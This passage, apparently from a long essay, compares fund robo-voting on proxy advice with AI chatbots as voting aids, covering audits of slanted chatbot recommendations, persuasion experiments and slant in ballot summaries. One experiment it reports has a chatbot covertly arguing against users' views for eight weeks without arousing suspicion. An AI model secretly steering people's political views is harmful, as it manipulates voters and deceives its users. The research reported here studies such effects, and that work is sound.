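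A fund that agrees with its adviser 99% of the time may still check the advice, since most items are routine and investors support management on more than 90% of them. To measure how many votes the advice changes, Shu (2020), in *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence*, compared ISS customers with other investors voting on the same directors. In 2012, customers were 17% more likely to oppose a director when ISS did, and by 2017 the gap was 27%. Shu takes these gaps as the share of customers' votes that ISS can influence. The figures are similar for funds that switched advisers. After 32 fund families joined ISS, their agreement with it in contested director elections rose by 22%, and after 46 families left, theirs fell by 20%.

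These effects are much larger than those of voting advice applications, which change a few votes in every hundred. Some families may have switched because their views had already moved toward or away from ISS's. But when a fund knows nothing about a director and the adviser it pays has already marked the vote, the fund has little reason to change it.

### Advice written to order

A count of funds that agree with standard advice misses those that automatically follow advice written for them. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) examines this practice using Glass Lewis's records for 2011–2017, which cover 25,046 funds at 333 institutions and 4.8 million ballots. Each ballot contains everything one fund voted on at one meeting. About 80% of the funds received custom advice. Nearly all of these had a policy tailored to them, and the rest, 1.4% of all funds, had chosen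 a ready-made policy, such as one for Catholic investors.

A custom voting policy is a set of rules that a fund and its adviser agree on before the main season of company meetings. The adviser then applies the rules at every company in which the fund owns shares. For example, Glass Lewis's standard policy opposes directors who sit on more than five boards, but a fund can raise the limit to six. Another fund might oppose the head of the committee that nominates directors if the board has too few women, but only at companies with lower returns than their competitors.

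The researchers couldn't see the custom recommendations, so they looked at ballots that the site had submitted automatically, which should match whatever it had filled in. Among funds on standard advice, 95% of these ballots followed Glass Lewis's standard recommendations on every item, and the other 5% probably reflect errors in identifying automatic ballots. Among funds on custom advice, 74% did, so after allowing for similar errors, custom advice differed from standard advice on about a fifth of ballots. When the ballot included an environmental or social proposal from a shareholder, 59% of the custom funds' automatic ballots followed the standard advice.

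So a single adviser can serve clients with very different opinions, which makes its power less uniform than its market share suggests. But Glass Lewis still applies the rules, and if it miscounts the boards a director sits on, the mistake can affect every client whose limit is near that number.

### Where the attention goes

The researchers classified 36% of the funds' ballots as submitted by hand and about 64% as automatic. The true automatic share is somewhat lower, because they counted every ballot cast on the automatic date as automatic, including some that funds had submitted by hand.

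Submitting a ballot by hand is a reasonable sign that someone looked at it. Funds on standard advice departed from that advice on at least one item in 26% of the ballots they submitted by hand, compared with 5% of the automatic ones. They presumably rubber-stamped some of the other hand-submitted ballots.

The share of ballots submitted by hand varied widely with the kind of advice a fund received:

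| Kind of advice | Share of funds | All meetings | Meetings with an environmental or social proposal | Meetings linked to an activist investor's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.3% | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| Tailored policy | 78.3% | 40% | 54% | 56% |
| Ready-made policy | 1.4% | 4% | 5% | 6% |

Hu and colleagues think a custom policy leads a fund to give less attention to votes the policy already covers and more to some others. If a fund on standard advice wants to support a climate proposal that its adviser opposes, it has to open the ballot and change the vote, while a fund whose custom policy supports such proposals can leave the ballot alone. Among funds that submitted fewer than 10% of their ballots by hand, those on custom advice departed from the standard recommendations about 20% of the time, and those on standard advice about 5%. In the few institutions with both kinds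 of fund, the custom funds were 14 percentage points less likely to submit a given ballot by hand.

Funds can then spend the time saved on contested votes. Funds with a tailored policy submitted many more ballots by hand when an activist investor was involved, while funds on standard advice hardly changed their behavior. The voting site helps by sending alerts that a fund can customize, for example to cover only companies in which it has a large stake.

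A simple model shows another way that custom advice could direct attention. Suppose a proposal is worth (*X* + *βY*)*s* to a fund if it passes. *X* is 1 if the proposal is good for all shareholders and −1 if it is bad. *Y* is 1 if the proposal also serves the fund's particular values and 0 if it doesn't. *β* is how much the fund cares about those values, and *s* is how much is at stake. The adviser judges *X* correctly with probability *p*. Standard advice reflects only this judgment, while custom advice also takes *Y* into account. The two can differ only if *β* is greater than 2*p* − 1.

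Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time and *β* is 0.65. The adviser thinks a proposal that serves the fund's values is bad for shareholders. The expected value of *X* is then −0.6, so the expected value of *X* + *βY* is 0.05, and the custom advice is a very weak yes. But there is an 80% chance that the proposal is bad for shareholders, in which case the fund would be better off voting no. If the fund sees that the standard advice is no and its custom advice is yes, it learns that the vote is a close call and worth investigating.

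This works only within a narrow range. The fund does more research than with standard advice alone only if *β* is below 2(2*p* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*), which is about 0.67 in this example. A fund with stronger values would follow its custom advice and do less research. In the model, the fund must also care enough about the vote to make research worthwhile. Hu and colleagues expect the alerts and the saved time to matter as well, but they can't separate the three effects with their data.

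The data also can't prove that custom policies caused the difference, because funds that care more about voting are more likely to pay for one. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing funds that submitted similar shares of all their ballots by hand. Among these, the funds with custom advice still used a larger share of their hand-submitted ballots on contested meetings. This is moderately good evidence that a voter with many decisions to make could let an aid handle the routine ones and study the rest, as defenders of advice suggest.

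But the funds with ready-made policies submitted almost nothing by hand, even when a meeting was contested. They held about twice as many companies on average as the other custom funds, and many had strong views on labor or environmental issues. A voter who picks "progressive" or "conservative" from a menu may behave more like these funds than like a fund that has worked out its own rules.

### Automatic submission and the regulator

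In November 2019, the SEC considered requiring voting sites to stop pre-filling votes on contested matters. According to Rose, a fund that did nothing would then effectively have abstained, making the sites purely advisory for those votes. The SEC also asked whether sites should disable automatic submission when a company had responded to an adviser's recommendation. Shu wrote to the SEC that many funds would otherwise never read the response, since 23% of ISS customers robo-voted in 2017, up from 12% in 2006.

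The final rule, in July 2020, required neither change. The SEC worried that disabling the automatic functions would leave funds short of time and raise their costs. Its guidance instead suggested that fund managers check a sample of the pre-filled votes and tell clients about any automatic voting.

Hu and colleagues think a ban could have backfired. If funds had to submit every ballot by hand, custom policies would save them less work, so more funds might use standard advice instead. They would also have less time for the most important votes. No ban was ever tried, so this is a prediction, but it fits how funds with custom policies divided their attention.

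Since then, the advisers have come under pressure. Glass Lewis said in October 2025 that it would stop issuing standard recommendations and offer only custom advice. In December, President Trump ordered regulators to scrutinize the advisers. That month, as *Robo-Voting* (2025) reports, SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda raised the possibility that funds relying on the same adviser could legally count as a group.

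AI has begun to replace proxy advisers too. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business stopped using them for votes at US companies and switched to Proxy IQ, an AI platform it had built. *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) calls this the first such move by a major asset manager. According to a company memo seen by ESG Today (*JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*), the platform would cover every part of the US voting process. It analyzes data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*). Proxy IQ is an AI voting aid if the portfolio managers make the final decisions, but they can study only a small part of what it recommends.

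Funds could also cast fewer votes. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026) blames much of the proxy advisers' power on a norm that fund managers should vote every share. Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees fund managers, concedes that the SEC's past actions encouraged managers to rely on proxy advisers. On December 1, 2026, the SEC issued guidance that managers needn't vote every share. Almazora (2026) explains in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that a manager and client can agree that the manager won't vote at all, will always abstain, or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers. This would leave funds with fewer votes to automate, but it might also leave some meetings without enough votes to be valid. By one estimate, this would happen at about 3% of meetings if index funds submitted no ballots.

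### How far citizens resemble funds

Automatic voting looks more tempting for funds than for most citizens because funds have so many votes to cast. At 15 minutes an item, Vanguard's votes for 2018 would take one person about 21 years of full-time work, while the long Oregon ballot would take less than a day. Funds are therefore a better guide to the frequent voting Hidalgo imagines than to ordinary elections.

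Many funds also vote mainly because they have to. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) describes shareholder voting as a "compliance cost": funds vote diligently but often care little about the result. Most citizens vote because they want to, which gives them more reason to think about their choices. But a citizen who comes to vote for governor may care no more about the county judges lower on the ballot than an index fund does about one of the thousands of directors it votes on.

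Other differences suggest that citizens would check less than funds do. Fund managers have a legal duty to vote in their clients' interest, and mutual funds must publish their votes, so researchers can detect robo-voting. Even so, Rose found 114 institutional investors that voted in lockstep with ISS or Glass Lewis in 2020. Citizens have no such duty, and because their ballots are secret, nobody could tell how many were robo-voting.

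Custom policies would probably work less well for citizens than for funds. The same few questions come up at thousands of companies, so a rule about directors who sit on too many boards saves a fund a lot of work. A citizen choosing between two candidates for mayor has to weigh their records, characters and promises, and may never face a similar choice again.

The biggest difference from the funds' ballots is that an AI voting aid casts no vote if the citizen does nothing. The funds' records show that professionals let most of their ballots go in automatically when they could, but not how many funds would have clicked "submit" without reading if the site had required a click.

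Small investors may be a closer match for ordinary citizens. Several large managers now let their funds' investors influence how the funds vote. *Voting Choice* (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2025, investors with more than 20% of the eligible assets at BlackRock, or over $800 billion, had chosen to vote directly, but these were mostly institutions. Almazora reports that Vanguard's program had 507,000 participants in July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. Weighted by the value of their investments, 38% chose a policy that generally follows company boards, and 28% chose the funds' own policy.

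But small investors in such programs can only pick a ready-made policy from a menu, and that policy then applies to every company in the fund. They have more influence than before, but no final say on any particular vote.

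## What happens when the advice is wrong or slanted

A voter's final say protects her only from errors she can notice. She will notice by the time she votes if a chatbot has recommended a party that isn't standing, but nothing on the screen or the ballot will look wrong if it has recommended her second-best party instead of her best. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Georgia voter who felt lazy after ChatGPT gave him a name was also "not sure that everything was correct". His doubt was reasonable, but it was too general for him to know which statement to check.

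### Audits of chatbots' voting advice

Researchers can test a chatbot's advice by inventing voters whose best-matching party they already know and checking whether the chatbot names it. The Dutch data protection authority did this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report in *Fact check* that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

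*AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Fifteen parties held seats at the time (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025). If the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party, those two would have come first in about 13% of cases. The Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

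The chatbots favored one big party on each side, at the expense of the center and smaller parties, rather than the left or the right as a whole. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model may pick whichever party "seems like a safe choice" for that end of the spectrum, and may fail to distinguish parties that agree on most issues. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a fairly young right-wing party that gets much less media coverage.

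Local parties did even worse. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the authority tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's model. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the email company Beeble, reports that fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party, although such parties often win a large share of the municipal vote. The chatbots also credited some parties with policies that were invented or the opposite of those in their manifestos. The post is a second-hand account, but a March 12 headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page agrees with its main finding.

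The broadcaster RTV Utrecht reported in February 2026 that a specialized voting aid had recommended parties that weren't standing. The Dutch government discussed AI voting aids, including one that runs on Claude, in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament. It warned that their answers often look good at first but remain unreliable even when the developers give the model very strict instructions.

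A smaller test in Hungary shows more of what individual voters would have seen. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the Berlin civil liberties group Liberties, describes tests of the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026, shortly before the parliamentary election. The researchers took the parties' positions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, and gave each chatbot a list of views identical to one party's. They then asked who to vote for, or how closely the views matched each party's as a percentage, and repeated each request ten times. The results focus on two lists, one matching Fidesz, then the governing party, and one matching Tisza, its main challenger.

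When the researchers asked whom to vote for, Gemini chose Fidesz for the Fidesz list all ten times, but chose Tisza for the Tisza list only once. ChatGPT chose Fidesz for the Fidesz list five times and never chose Tisza for the Tisza list. It named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza list. That small party had almost no chance of winning the 5% of votes it needed to enter parliament, so a voter with Tisza's views who followed this advice would probably have wasted her vote.

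Nearly all the answers also discussed parties that weren't running. The percentages changed between identical requests. One answer gave the Fidesz list a 25–35% match with MSZP, a party on the left, and another gave it 60–70%. Ten repetitions are too few to give exact error rates, but the gap between ten correct answers for one party and one for the other is too large to blame on chance.

Tisza later won a two-thirds majority. In the Liberties piece *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Simon writes that the study doesn't claim the errors affected the result, but that such errors could matter more in a closer election.

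A slant like this can arise without anyone intending it. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes an experiment from the last week of Japan's snap election in early 2026. Two researchers sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models did well in one respect, because they responded mainly to policy. Changing a voter's stance on a single issue moved a party's share of the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing the voter's gender or region moved it by only 0.5 to 7 points.

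But the models sent left-leaning voters overwhelmingly to the Japanese Communist Party, which has about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house. At least three other parties held broadly similar positions on the issues in the experiment. The researchers later repeated the basic experiment with the newest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also favored the Communists.

The researchers suspect that the models' sources are to blame. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper that anyone can read online, while Japan's big newspapers block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages. The party's website was among the sources the models cited most. When the researchers asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models classified every major newspaper correctly but often mistook the party's site for independent journalism. The researchers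 didn't test what happens when a model can read the blocked newspapers, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

Campaigns have begun trying to influence what chatbots say about them. According to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), the progressive group Run For Something has built CampSight, a tool that shows campaigns what chatbots do and don't mention about their candidates. A campaign could slant chatbots' advice by writing its web pages for chatbots to read, without help from the companies that own the chatbots.

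The evidence from other countries is patchier. In the German simulation by Atkinson and Saproza, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did. In the United States, MIT researchers are collecting the answers chatbots give different users, but they told the New York Times that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). Companies have since replaced many of the audited models, so the exact error rates may no longer hold.

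### Which faults a voter can see

The audits turned up faults that differ greatly in how easily one person could catch them.

| Fault | What a voter needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|
| Recommending a party that isn't standing | The ballot |
| Leaving out a local party | The full list of parties in her municipality |
| Giving a party a policy it doesn't hold | The party's manifesto |
| Giving different percentages for the same views | A second try with the same question |
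| Ranking the wrong party first | A reliable questionnaire to compare with |
| Sending too many people to one party | The answers that thousands of other users got |

A voter will easily notice a party that isn't standing. She can catch a false policy or an unstable percentage in a few minutes, but she needs a reason to check, and the chatbots in Liberties' test gave users little reason to. They rarely expressed uncertainty about particular results, and when they first declined to tell the user how to vote, they usually gave detailed guidance anyway.

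However careful voters are, they can't tell from their own advice that a chatbot sends too many people to one party. Suppose four parties suit 1,000 left-leaning voters equally well. An adviser that breaks ties at random would send about 250 voters to each party, while one that always breaks them the same way would send all 1,000 to a single party. None of those voters would have received bad advice, so leaving the final decision to them can't correct the slant.

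A chatbot that ranks the wrong party first is a harder case for defenders of AI voting aids, because the voter gets bad advice and could in principle find out by filling in the StemWijzer questionnaire and comparing the results. But a voter who does that hardly needs the chatbot's ranking, and there is often no such questionnaire for county judge races or ballot measures.

### How far a slanted adviser moves people

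Separately from the audits of what chatbots recommend, a group of experiments measured how much people's views change when a chatbot argues for one side. David Rand, a Cornell professor who has worked on many of these experiments, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the models persuade because they produce factual claims and are "just good clear explainers". The same qualities make a chatbot useful as a voting aid.

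Lin and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American part, in which more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the chatbot that favored Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. This shift would have changed few votes, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 on that scale still prefers Trump.

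Views on policies move further. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The conversations raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video advertisement. On a proposal to raise the minimum wage, the chatbots increased opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The researchers took the estimate for the advertisement from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

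Claude was the most persuasive of the four models, and Grok was generally the least. None of them declined to persuade people in this first experiment. The typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant, so participants mostly read. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, while the arguments were still fresh.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, studied what makes these conversations persuasive by having 19 language models argue about politics using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 2.26 percentage points further than simply telling it to persuade. Chen and colleagues used the same facts-and-evidence instruction in their first experiment and found no overall advantage. It seemed to make Claude slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1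 clearly less so. So there may be no single technique that auditors or voters can watch for.

The participants in all these studies had agreed to talk about a political subject with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues designed their eight-week experiment to find out what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, but the third also had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

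Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one of the survey questions as a ballot measure on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points. Hidden persuasion would have changed it by 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

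Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because users rarely encountered it, and the conversations that contained it typically devoted only 54 words to basic income. Even users who received such arguments shifted their views by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more opportunities for persuasion didn't shift further than others. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less inclined to keep using it, so a company that made its chatbot more persuasive would risk losing more of them.

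### Why a voting aid may be the exception

These results are reassuring about a chatbot that slips politics into a conversation about meal plans, but less so about a voting aid, because the user brings up the election herself. The aid can then discuss the candidates at length without seeming odd. If it favors one of them, she may see nothing suspicious in that, since she asked for a recommendation.

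Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when users raise politics themselves. But they say users rarely do, since only about 0.7% of the conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterms. They add that those who do are probably the most politically engaged, who are also the hardest to persuade.

Neither reply settles the matter. One conversation the night before the vote is enough to decide how someone votes. An engaged voter may have firm views on the Senate race but know nothing about the candidates for county judge. Claude's users were especially likely to want help deciding in that kind of contest.

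Another part of the same study comes closer to a slanted voting aid, because the user deliberately raised the subject and the chatbot slanted its answer. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced account of the pros and cons of social media and others a more favorable one. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was about five times that of hidden persuasion and about half that of the open conversation.

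To estimate how such effects could change an election, suppose that 21% of voters use an aid, the share of US adults who told AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Suppose also that every aid favors the same side. If users shift by 1 point on average, the measure's share of the total vote moves by about 0.2 points (0.21 × 1). If the average shift is 21 points, it moves by 4.4 points (0.21 × 21). The table also includes a middle case of 10 points, which is a rough conversion of the social media result, and a second column for the 10% who had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for.

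| Average shift among users | Change in the total if 21% use an aid | Change in the total if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 10 points | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 21 points | 4.4 points | 2.1 points |

A 4.4-point shift from no to yes would change the gap between them by 8.8 points, because each vote that yes gains is one that no loses. A measure heading for a 54–46 defeat would then narrowly pass.

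But 4.4 points is an upper bound for a measure like this one. The 21% includes people who only planned to use AI, and users are spread over several companies' chatbots, so a single company could reach only some of them. The experiment also measured opinions within minutes of the conversation, and such effects can fade. The effect of a British voting advice application fell by more than half between its first use and election day.

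The chatbot also had an easier job in the experiment than a campaign would face. It argued against whatever each person already thought, so everyone was a possible convert. A company that wanted a measure to pass could win over only the users who didn't already support it. If half of its users already supported the measure, the 4.4 points would shrink to roughly 2.2, and probably to less for basic income, because the open conversation moved people who started out against that policy only about half as far as those who started out in favor.

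Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it. The researchers expect smaller effects on polarized issues and in prominent elections. In a contest voters know nothing about, the shift among users could be larger than 21 points, because they would have nothing to weigh against the advice. None of these experiments covered such a contest. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, which the researchers didn't try.

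Even the middle case would decide many close elections, so the final say limits a slanted model's power without making it harmless.

### Errors that everyone shares

Voters make mistakes on their own, and a chatbot may make fewer. Whether its advice is then an improvement depends partly on whether its errors all favor the same side.

Suppose candidates A and B have 500,000 supporters each, and one voter in ten picks the wrong candidate by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 50,000 of A's supporters vote for B and about 50,000 of B's vote for A. These mistakes nearly cancel out, and one candidate typically gains only about 300 votes. Now suppose voters make no mistakes of their own, but a popular chatbot misreports B's record, and 50,000 of B's supporters believe it and vote for A. There are half as many mistakes as before, but A wins by 550,000 to 450,000.

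Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. The Californians who misread the rent control measure in 1980 had all read the same confusing text, and far more of its supporters than its opponents voted the wrong way. A false advertisement can also mislead thousands of people at once. But a rival campaign can see the advertisement and answer it, which it can't do with private conversations.

If only some voters check the advice, the error shrinks but still favors A, and no opposite error offsets it. For example, if one in five of the misled voters rejects the advice, A still gains 40,000 votes that should have gone to B. To remove the error, nearly all the affected voters would have to notice it, or somebody would have to correct the chatbot.

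Asking a second chatbot can help a voter catch errors only if the two chatbots don always make the same ones. If each is wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if their errors are always the same, in which case the second opinion only adds confidence. The Japanese experiment suggests that models from different companies can share errors, since all four companies' models would have named the same party to left-leaning voters. A StemWijzer result or a newspaper's endorsement is a better second opinion because it doesn't come from a language model.

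One advantage of shared errors is that once someone finds them, the company can fix the model for everyone who uses it, whereas no regulator can correct a million separate misreadings of a ballot. But a correction doesn't help voters who have already mailed their ballots, and the Dutch authority published its warning only eight days before the election.

### Which influence would be legitimate

Advice can change votes without doing harm. If a chatbot accurately explains what a measure would do and a voter changes her mind as a result, most people would call that an improvement, even if the same explanation moves thousands of others in the same direction. A test that counts every shift in votes as bias would therefore misclassify good advice as biased.

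*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts from opposing sides. Then they survey them again. People who disagree about a policy can still agree that this is a fair way to change minds, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinions should move.

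Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and chatbot design from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 people talk for about ten minutes with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Most discussed some of the proposals, and a control group talked about travel. The models had no instruction to argue for either side.

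About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction in these conversations as in the deliberative polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. The six models moved people in very similar ways, so switching to another chatbot won't help if the influence is unsound.

The chatbots' effects only partly matched those of the deliberative polls. The polls brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a 0-to-10 scale, but the chatbots didn't narrow the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain this, but they didn't test it.

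When used to judge voting aids, the comparison works best for ballot measures. An auditor could run a deliberative poll on a measure, have other voters discuss it with the chatbot, and look for large differences between the two groups' views. If people turned against a tax after hearing both sides but became more supportive of it after talking to the chatbot, the auditor would have a reason to investigate. Hewitt and colleagues consider differences especially worrying when they would benefit the company that made the model. The chatbot might still be right, for example because it supplied a fact that the briefing materials left out.

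The method is much harder to apply to candidates, because a deliberative poll takes months to organize and nobody will hold one for every county judge. Passing the test shows only that opinions moved in the same direction, which a chatbot could achieve through flattery or pressure. Hewitt and colleagues therefore warn developers against training models to score well on it.

A disclosure rule would be easier to apply to candidates. According to The New Republic, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in the summer of 2026 to treat steering a chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud. Such a rule could deter a company from secretly promoting a candidate. It would not address the slants in the Dutch and Japanese results if, as seems likely, nobody chose them, because the companies would have no objective to disclose.

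## How the wording of a ballot summary affects the vote

Summarizing a ballot measure involves selection, as Lazar and Manuali point out, so a summary can be slanted even though it recommends nothing and looks like the safest kind of voting aid. Many voters read nothing else about a measure. When a 2012 survey linked to a measure's full text directly below the summary, only 6% of respondents clicked the link. *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (Treisman, 2026) reports that Americans considered 146 statewide measures in the 2026 midterm cycle, so slanted summaries could affect many laws.

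### How an accurate summary can steer

A summary can influence voters by mentioning only some of a measure's effects. Campaigners in Massachusetts wanted a vote in November 2026 on cutting the state income tax from 5% to 4%. Someone with $80,000 in taxable income would eventually save $800 a year. The cut could also cost the state $5 billion in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Massachusetts Judges Target Income Tax Ballot Question Wording* (2026). A summary that gave only the $800 figure would make the cut look more attractive than one that gave only the $5 billion figure.

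Labels involve similar choices. *Ballot Measures for the November 2026 election*, a page on the nonpartisan website California Choices, lists one proposition as "Extend High Income Tax to Provide Permanent Funding for Schools and Healthcare" and another as "One-Time Wealth Tax on Billionaires". Both labels indicate who would pay, but only the first indicates what the money would fund. A third label is "Limit Voters' Ability to Raise Revenues for Local Government Services", where the proposition's supporters would probably have written "taxes" instead of "revenues".

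The order of the facts and the choice of whose arguments to include can also matter. California's Proposition 33 of 2024 would have repealed a state law that keeps cities and counties from imposing rent control on single-family homes and newer housing. Here are two accurate one-sentence summaries of it:

- Proposition 33 would let cities and counties limit rents for tenants whom local rent control can't cover today, including those in single-family homes.
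- Proposition 33 would repeal statewide limits on rent control, letting local governments restrict what owners charge for single-family homes and new housing, which critics warn could discourage construction.

The sentence about tenants presents current law as a gap in their protection and leaves out the possible effect on construction. The sentence about owners starts with the repeal of a limit on government and includes the critics' warning, but not the supporters' argument that the measure would ease the housing crisis. Neither sentence contains a factual error. Nobody has tested these two sentences on voters, but there is evidence about similar differences in wording.

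### Ballot titles written by people

*State ballot questions and the power of wording*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes an experiment in which Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann showed 828 people a ballot question on same-sex marriage. About 39% voted yes when it was titled "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", compared with slightly more than 50% when it was titled "Protect Marriage". The title had a marked effect on people without a college education and little or no effect on college graduates.

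Few people switched between yes and no. The titles mainly affected whether people voted on the question at all, so a summary could change a result by getting one side's less certain supporters to skip it.

A chatbot's summary will rarely be as blunt as "Protect Marriage", so its effect will probably be smaller. But Hastings and Cann don't think anyone can write a title without a frame, meaning a slant in how it presents the issue. Even the Center for Civic Design's *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence*, a guide to plain and informative wording, offers "Increasing funding for public schools" as a good title, though it mentions the benefit and not the cost.

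Wording matters less when voters have other information. In a 2010 national survey experiment, about 6,100 Americans considered measures on same-sex marriage and public funding of abortion, and saw one of two descriptions of each. The wording could change votes even on these contentious issues, but it had much less effect on people who also saw endorsements from prominent interest groups.

Real campaigns also seem to reduce the effect of wording. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, studied two California propositions from 2010 whose wording had led to court challenges. They concluded that wording affects the result when a measure gets relatively little attention. For Proposition 23, which had a vigorous campaign, they found no statistically significant effect.

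Many measures get no such campaign. The University of Florida's *Yes, No, or No Idea?* describes a study of 40 real ballot items that had received little media coverage. People who knew little about an item relied on their feelings, including their sense of how well they understood the text. A summary might therefore gain votes for a measure simply by being easy to read.

A chatbot could reduce the influence of its own wording by listing who supports and opposes each measure. That would help some voters, but probably not all. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, found that voters made only limited use of endorsements on three ballot measures. The chatbot would also have to choose which endorsements to list from perhaps dozens.

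### Slant and omission in AI summaries

Language models leave out some people's views more than others'. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested how well five models represented each speaker when summarizing European Parliament debates. The models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. They also represented English speakers more faithfully than others, and left-of-center parties better than the rest. The gap between parties came mostly from omission, so a reader who checked each sentence of a summary wouldn't notice it.

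The evidence on framing seems contradictory. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that news summaries by several language models used framing more often than summaries by human writers, even on science and public health. But Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, found that AI summaries tend to have less slant than the original articles. They tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets. About 31% of the ideologically slanted articles got a more neutral summary, and about 95% of the neutral articles got a neutral one.

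Both findings can be true because the studies used different comparisons. A summary can be milder than a partisan article and still be more slanted than a careful editor's summary of the same article. The 95% figure is encouraging for ballot measures, since a chatbot that summarizes a neutral official analysis will probably stay neutral most of the time.

However, the browsers treated the two parties differently. They toned down 41% of the articles that favored Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suspect this reflects differences in how the articles expressed their views. They also found that 2.5% of the sentences in an average summary contradicted the article and another 14.7% contained something the article didn't support. Most of these problems were loose wording or added background, and few were outright inventions.

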